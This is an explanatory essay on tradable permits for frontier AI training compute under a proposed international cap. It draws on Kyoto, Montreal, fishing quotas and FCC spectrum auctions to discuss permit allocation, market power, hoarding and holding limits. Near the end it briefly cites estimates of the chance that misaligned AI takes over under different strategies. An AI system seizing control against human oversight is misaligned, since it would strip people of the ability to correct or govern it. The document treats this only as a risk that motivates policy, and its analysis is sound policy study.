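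In principle, trading could make the initial division of permits less important. Suppose the cap is 10^28 FLOP a year and permits cost $1 million per 10^24. If the United States received 4% of the permits and wanted to keep using 75%, it would have to buy 7,100 permits for $7.1 billion. That is about 1% of the $670 billion that Phillips-Robins and colleagues expected America's biggest technology companies to spend on computing clusters in 2026. But China might refuse to sell, which would leave both countries with the shares they negotiated. A steelmaker will sell carbon permits to a foreign competitor for a high enough price, but a government that thinks AI will decide the balance of military power may not sell training permits to its main rival at any price.

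Countries in Plan A settle disputes through bargaining power. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that international agreements are supposed to narrow what countries bargain over. The World Trade Organization, for example, has procedures for settling disputes so that the stronger side doesn't simply win. Any procedure that suited either the United States or China would tend to be unacceptable to the other, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote. The essay also doubts that China would want a deal. China leads in electricity, batteries and industrial robots, and may not believe that being eight months behind in AI threatens it.

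A member of the AI Futures Project replied to the essay that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better procedure. He thought that even muddling through case by case would be better than no agreement, and that whichever country was falling behind would have more reason to want one. These are fair reasons to make a deal, but they leave open how to divide a fixed number of permits. Another reader, sympathetic to the plan, expected the caps on robots to be the hardest part to negotiate, because the United States would object to shares based on how many robots each country already had.

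### A warning from Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 shows what can happen when negotiators get the shares wrong. It capped the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries for 2008–12 and let them trade permits. Most had to cut emissions below their 1990 level, but Russia and Ukraine only had to stay at theirs. Their industries had collapsed with the Soviet Union, so their emissions were already far below that level. They ended up with billions of tonnes of permits that they didn't need and hadn't done anything to earn, which critics called "hot air". Any country that bought them could emit more without anyone else emitting less. Several governments later promised not to buy surplus permits carried over into the next period.

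An AI agreement could easily repeat this. If India would use 2 units of training but received 10 in return for signing, it could sell 8 to American developers. Total training would then be 8 units higher than if India had received only what it needed. Negotiators could still use extra permits to attract members, as long as they took them from other countries' shares instead of adding them to the total.

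Kyoto also did little to stop countries from staying out. The United States never ratified it, Canada withdrew, and China had no cap. *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2011) estimated that countries with binding limits increased the carbon embodied in their imports from countries without limits by around 8%. That is more leakage than the studies of the EU market found, though Kyoto covered whole economies.

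### A better example from Montreal

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Each country's limits were based on what it had produced and consumed in 1986. Countries could transfer production quotas to one another as long as their combined production stayed within their combined limits. If two countries could each make 100 tonnes, one could close its factory and let the other make 200. That let companies concentrate production in their most efficient factories without raising the total.

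Members also stopped trading CFCs with countries that hadn't joined. A country that stayed outside therefore couldn't build an industry to supply the members, and would lose its own suppliers. Developing countries got an extra ten years to comply and money from a common fund. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the agreement, and production of CFCs had almost ended.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a similar penalty for AI. Countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified that they regulated frontier training properly. Chips suit this approach because few companies can make them. Belfield counts one to three companies at many steps of the supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the goods that nuclear exporters control. The rule would stop developers from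 moving training to a country like the Emirates, which has to import its chips, although chips already there would keep working.

But CFCs were an easier case. Chemical companies found substitutes at a reasonable cost, and nobody thought that the country with the most CFCs would dominate the world. A chip ban would also put the least pressure on China, which makes its own chips and has lived with American export controls for years. China would need another reason to join, such as a large enough share of the cap or its own fear of what uncontrolled AI might do.

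## Would a few companies end up with most of the permits?

Each country would have to divide its share of a world cap among its own developers. In the United States, a handful of developers would start far ahead. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity that five leading American developers used at the end of 2025, measured in H100-equivalent chips.

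| Developer | Best estimate | 90% range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% |

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding up the results. If these five held all the permits in these proportions, the index would be about 2,200. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated, and even five equal companies would score 2,000. The estimates cover all AI work, though, so shares of training alone could be quite different. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and half for inference.

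The five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for 15–20%. If their compute quadrupled every year while the world total tripled, a 20% share would grow to about 80% in five years. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, but it shows how quickly the industry could become more concentrated without a cap.

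A developer with plenty of permits could still depend on a rival for chips, because a few companies own most of the world's AI compute. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the compute they use. Anthropic's suppliers include two competitors, Google and SpaceX, and it agreed this year to pay SpaceX up to $15 billion a year.

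### Moving the permit price

In a competitive market, no company is large enough to affect the price of a permit. *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (Hahn, 1984) shows that a company large enough to do so will buy too few permits if it is a buyer, to keep the price down, and sell too few if it is a seller, to keep the price up.

Take developer A from the earlier example, which values its next unit of compute at 100 − 10x. Replace B with a group of small developers that together value their next unit as B did, at 60 minus 10 times what they already use. The cap is still 8. If A uses x units, the group uses 8 − x, and the permit price is what another unit is worth to the group:

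price = 60 − 10(8 − x) = 10x − 20

The more A uses, the more everyone pays. If the government gives A g free permits and the rest to the group, A buys x − g permits, or sells some if this is negative. It does best where

100 − 10x = (10x − 20) + 10(x − g)

The left side is the value of one more unit to A. The right side is the price of that unit plus the extra A pays on all the other permits it buys. Solving for x gives x = 4 + g/3.

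| Free permits for A | A uses | Small developers use | Permit price | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 20 | 480 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 30 | 510 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 40 | 520 |
| 8 | 6.7 | 1.3 | 46.7 | 516 |

If A receives no free permits, it stops buying at 4 units because a fifth would make the first four more expensive, and the whole gain of 40 from trading is lost. If A receives all 8 free, it sells too few to the small developers. As Chavez and Stranlund (2003) explain, Hahn found that companies meet the cap at the lowest total cost only if the large one receives exactly as many permits as it will choose to hold, which is 6 here. To choose that number, the government would have to know what compute is worth to everyone, which a permit market is supposed to make unnecessary.

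Frontier AI has several large developers, whereas Hahn's model has one large company and many small ones. Montero's *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets* extends the model to cover two or more large companies that also compete for customers, as well as saved permits, collusion and auctions. If the government auctions every permit, all the developers are buyers, so the main danger is that they all understate their demand.

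### Outbidding a newcomer

A large developer might also buy permits to stop competitors from using them. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery described this motive in a 1982 paper about patents. Suppose an established company earns 100 a year as the only seller of some AI service. If a newcomer gets a permit to train a competing model, competition pushes prices down and each company earns 35. The permit is therefore worth 35 to the newcomer. The established company would lose 65 if the newcomer got it, so it will pay up to 65 to prevent that, even if it never uses the permit.

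An established company can outbid a new competitor for permits whenever one seller would earn more than two competitors would earn together (100 against 70 in this example). This is usually the case, because competition lowers prices. The established company pays for its winning bid with money that its customers would have saved if the competitor had entered the market.

Buying permits to keep out a newcomer is much less likely to work when there are several established companies. Suppose five developers earn 20 each, and a sixth would reduce everyone's profit to 16. The newcomer will pay up to 16 for a permit. The five would lose 20 in total, which is more than that bid, but each would lose only 4, so none will outbid the newcomer alone. They could share the cost, but competition law forbids such collusion.

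Selling many permits also makes it expensive to exclude a newcomer. If the government sells six permits and the newcomer needs only one for its run, a monopolist has to win all six to keep it out. At 35 each, that would cost 210 to protect 65 of profit. But if a competitive run needs half of the cap, two purchases would be enough to block everyone, so a very tight cap makes exclusion a risk again.

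Gilbert and Newbery assumed that whoever spends the most on research is certain to get the invention. Reinganum, in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, dropped this assumption and found that a newcomer may then have more reason to invest. A developer that replaces a model earning 100 with one earning 120 gains only 20, while a newcomer with the same new model gains 120. This difference matters less in an auction for a single permit. If the new model would make the old one worthless, the established developer gains 20 by winning and also avoids losing 100 to the newcomer, so both would pay up to 120 for a permit to train a model sure to work.

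Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, pointed to another assumption, that the winner can't resell the right. If the winner can resell it, a newcomer with better technology always wins, and nobody buys a patent just to block others. However, one company still ends up doing all the production. In the example, the two companies together earn 70 as competitors and 100 as a single seller, so one can buy out the other and they can share the extra 30. Training permits would be tradable by design, so making resale easy would help the better developer but wouldn't protect competition. A regulator would have to review large permit sales as it reviews mergers.

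### Would trading help small companies?

Bornstein and Bedi expect trading to make the AI industry more competitive. Small companies that use power efficiently would sell their surplus allowances to wasteful larger ones and use the money to buy chips or to stay in business until they had more customers. The governing body could also reduce the allowances of a company that behaved monopolistically.

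Their formula gives most of the benefit to big companies, though, because free allowances rise with past use. Suppose a start-up used 1 unit of compute last year and a large company used 100, and each needs 0.8 units of power per unit of compute where the benchmark allows 1. The start-up can sell 0.2 units and the large company can sell 20. Large companies may well be among the efficient ones. Bornstein and Bedi report that Google cut its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold. A company too small to be covered would get no allowances to sell.

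If the cap applied to training rather than inference, a small developer that sold its permits would give up the training they allowed. The money might keep it in business, but there would be one fewer company at the frontier.

### Fishing quotas

For more than thirty years, several countries have let fishing companies trade shares of a national catch. The government sets the total for each species every year, and a company with 2% of the cod quota may catch 2% of that year's cod total.

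The US surf clam fishery adopted tradable quotas in 1990 without a numerical limit on quota ownership, and its fleet shrank from 128 boats to fewer than 60 within a few years. Much of this decline was intended, since the fishery had far too many boats for the number of clams, and owners saved money by idling the extra ones.

Iceland extended tradable quotas to nearly all its fisheries in 1991. The ten largest companies held about a quarter of the quota in the early 1990s and about two-thirds by late 2021. Since 1998 the law has barred any company or group of related companies from holding more than 12% of the total by value. If everyone obeys this limit, at least nine companies or groups must hold quota, since eight could hold only 96%.

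In 2021 a large capelin quota pushed the company Brim over the limit, to more than 13%. Brim got back under it by selling some quota to its largest shareholder. The law treated two companies as related only if one controlled the other, and the shareholder owned slightly less than half of Brim, so their quotas were counted separately. Both companies complied with the limit, but it did not spread control.

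Alaska chose much stricter rules for halibut in 1995. Depending on the area, one person may hold roughly 0.5–1.5% of the quota, and most people who buy quota must be on the boat when the fish are caught. The number of holders still fell by about half over two decades from around 4,800, but more than 2,000 remained, so strict limits evidently can preserve a fishery of small owners. Such limits suit halibut because a small boat can fish profitably. They would suit frontier AI less well, because a company with permits for only a hundredth of a frontier training run could not train a frontier model.

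### Spectrum caps and small bidders

In 1994 the FCC barred any mobile operator from holding more than 45 MHz of the roughly 180 MHz of spectrum then available in an area, which guaranteed room for at least four operators. It raised the limit to 55 MHz in 2001, then abolished it at the start of 2003 and judged each deal separately instead. The country then had six national operators. Cingular bought AT&T Wireless in 2004, Sprint bought Nextel in 2005, and T-Mobile bought Sprint in 2020, which left three.

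Abolishing the cap made such mergers easier, but officials still had to approve each one, and operators had other reasons to merge, such as the high fixed cost of a national network. Call prices also kept falling after 2003, though we can't know whether they would have fallen faster with six operators.

In a later auction, which ended in 2017, the FCC reserved up to 30 of the 70 MHz on sale in each area for companies without much low-frequency spectrum, which travels further and passes through walls better. T-Mobile, already a large company, qualified in most places and bought 45% of all the spectrum sold. The reserve helped a weaker competitor against Verizon and AT&T but did not produce new companies.

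Discounts for small bidders caused a much longer dispute. A 25% discount lets a company that is willing to pay 90 bid 120 and beat a rival that bids 100. In the auction that closed in January 2015, two companies with almost no revenue, Northstar Wireless and SNR Wireless, used this discount, worth $3.3 billion, to win licences with bids totalling $13.3 billion. DISH, a satellite television company with billions in revenue, had an 85% stake in each and supplied most of the money.

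The FCC refused the discounts in August 2015 because it found that DISH controlled both companies. The companies replied that they had disclosed their agreements and modelled them on ones the FCC had accepted before. They paid full price for some licences and defaulted on the rest. In 2017 a federal appeals court agreed that DISH was in control, but ordered the FCC to give the companies a chance to change their agreements. The FCC turned them down again in 2020, and the court upheld that decision in 2022. The FCC resold many of the defaulted licences in 2026. DISH and its partners had also bid against one another for the same licences, which made the competition look stronger than it was. The FCC has since restricted joint bidding.

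### Limits on holdings of training permits

A holding limit would be the most direct remedy, and its cost depends on how tight it is. In the earlier auction of ten permits among four developers, A values its permits at 90, 80, 70, 60, 50 and 40. We assume here that everyone bids truthfully.

| Most permits one developer may hold | A, B, C and D win | Total value | Price | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
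| No limit | 5, 3, 1, 1 | 688 | 45 | 450 |
| 4 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 683 | 35 | 350 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 3, 1 | 653 | 25 | 250 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 523 | Minimum price | 8 × minimum price |

With a limit of four permits per developer, A's fifth permit goes to C, which values it at 45 instead of 50. That loss is small, and A might have bid for only four permits anyway to keep the price down. With a limit of three, two permits move from A to C and the loss rises to 35. With a limit of two, the four developers can buy only eight permits in total, so two go unsold.

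This loss of value occurs only if A's bids reflect what it would gain from using the permits. If A bids 50 for its fifth permit, but 10 of that is for keeping C out of the market, then using the permit is worth 40 to A and 45 to C. In that case, the limit puts the permit to better use by leaving it for C.

The holding limit also restricts the size of the largest run. With a cap of 10^27 FLOP and a holding limit of 25%, nobody could use more than 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in a run, which is half the estimate for Grok 4. A government that wanted to keep allowing runs the size of Grok 4's would have to raise the limit to at least 50% or the cap to at least 2 × 10^27 FLOP. If it wanted smaller runs, a per-run ceiling would be simpler.

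The examples of DISH and Brim show that how well a limit works depends on how it defines an owner. Google invests in Anthropic, rents it chips and competes with it, but Iceland's test of control would count the two companies' permits separately. The old American spectrum cap generally counted a licence towards the total of anyone who owned at least 20% of the company holding it. That rule is harder to evade, but it might stop start-ups from raising money from the few companies rich enough to fund a frontier training run. DISH's control came largely from its contracts, so a regulator should also look at who finances the permits and who decides what to train.

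### Helping newcomers and discouraging hoarding

The government could reserve some permits for newcomers and universities. A reserve of five per cent of a 10^27 FLOP cap would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for two training runs the size of GPT-4 but not for a frontier model of 2026. Renting the chips to use all of it would cost about $70 million, at $2 an hour per chip. Some universities would prefer to sell their permits to a big developer. Allowing those sales would turn the reserve into a research subsidy, but banning them would leave some permits unused. Most academic work wouldn't need permits anyway if the cap covered only the riskiest runs.

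A discount would be riskier than a reserve because it attracts companies like DISH's partners. A fixed cap on each bidder's total discount, which the FCC adopted after that auction, makes setting up a front less worthwhile.

One-year permits would force an established developer to outbid newcomers every year. But they would not undo an advantage it had already gained, because a developer that bought most of one year's permits could keep using and selling the resulting model long after the permits expired.

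Hoarding is harder to deal with. *Further Results on Permit Markets with Market Power and Cheating* (Malik, 2001) studies a market in which one company has market power and some others emit more than their permits allow. Malik showed that the powerful company may hold more permits than it needs, which takes them out of use, and that some market power may be good for society because it can offset the harm from cheating. The same could be true of training. If one company leaves permits unused while others secretly exceed theirs, the total stays closer to the cap.

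But A's idle permits also keep rivals small. The government could address this without forcing A to train by making developers offer permits for resale if they have not scheduled a run by the middle of the year. Rivals could then buy the permits at the market price, and A would keep the money. Permits that nobody bought would expire.

Public reporting of holdings would help outsiders notice hoarding and hidden owners. It would also help developers guess one another's demand, which would make it easier for them to hold down the price at the next auction. The regulator could collect the information immediately but publish it only after the auction, and require bidders to disclose their partners beforehand.

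### Are fewer developers safer?

Some people would welcome fewer permit holders. An agency can put permanent inspectors in three companies more easily than in thirty. Having more developers also makes it more likely that one of them will be reckless. If each has an independent 2% chance of causing a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one is about 6% with three developers, 10% with five and 18% with ten. Three companies that can watch one another may also find it easier to agree to go slowly, and a leader with no close rival can spend months on safety without losing its lead.

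The accident figures assume that each developer's risk doesn't depend on how many developers there are. Under a fixed cap, each of ten developers would train less than each of three, and a developer that held most of the permits could do larger and more dangerous runs. If most of the economy relied on its model, its failures would also affect more people.

The other objection is about political power. Bornstein and Bedi ask who could stop a company that reached artificial general intelligence if only a few were able to build it. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that if AI itself doesn't take over, the race ends by default with one company winning, perhaps the way Google won internet search. That company might collect most of the income that now goes to workers. He then expects its government to merge with it, seize it or lose power to it. A permit regulator would be weak long before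 that, because punishing a company with 60% of the permits could halt most of the country's frontier training.

Growiec and colleagues suggest that concentration may be hard to avoid even without permits. Frontier models cost a great deal to train, but once a model exists, its owner can copy it onto every available chip almost at once, so most customers can use the best one or two. A holding limit controls how many companies may train models, but customers could still choose only the top few.

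The AI Futures Project's comparison of strategies supports parts of both arguments. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports estimates by Eli Lifland, a member of the project. Lifland puts the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% if companies keep racing, 50% under a plan to sabotage China's AI programme, and 72% under Plan A, which spreads AI among many companies. In the published scenario for the sabotage plan, the main American laboratories' work is also merged into one project under the president. Lifland says he is not at all confident in the exact numbers. The plans also differ in how long they delay superintelligence and whether China cooperates, so the estimates can't show how much the number of developers matters.

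If governments adopt Plan A, the AI Futures Project expects about ten companies in three to six countries to have at least 25% as much compute as the leader by 2035. Epoch AI's best estimates suggest that five American companies already meet that standard, including SpaceXAI, which has about 35% as much as OpenAI. The forecast therefore mainly involves adding about five rivals, many of them abroad, rather than breaking up today's leaders.

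In Plan A, those rivals come from rules that make developers publish their research and give smaller countries a share of the compute for joining, not from the permit auctions, which sell to the highest bidder. Alexander is less optimistic than the group about the result. He worries that a government could adopt Plan A's proposed ban on models with freely downloadable weights but leave out the duty to publish research. A reader in an online debate about the plan objected more broadly that the governments and companies carrying it out would always gain by choosing a version that kept more power for themselves. A member of the AI Futures Project had argued that such abuses would be harder with more companies in more countries and with the public able to see how they train their models.
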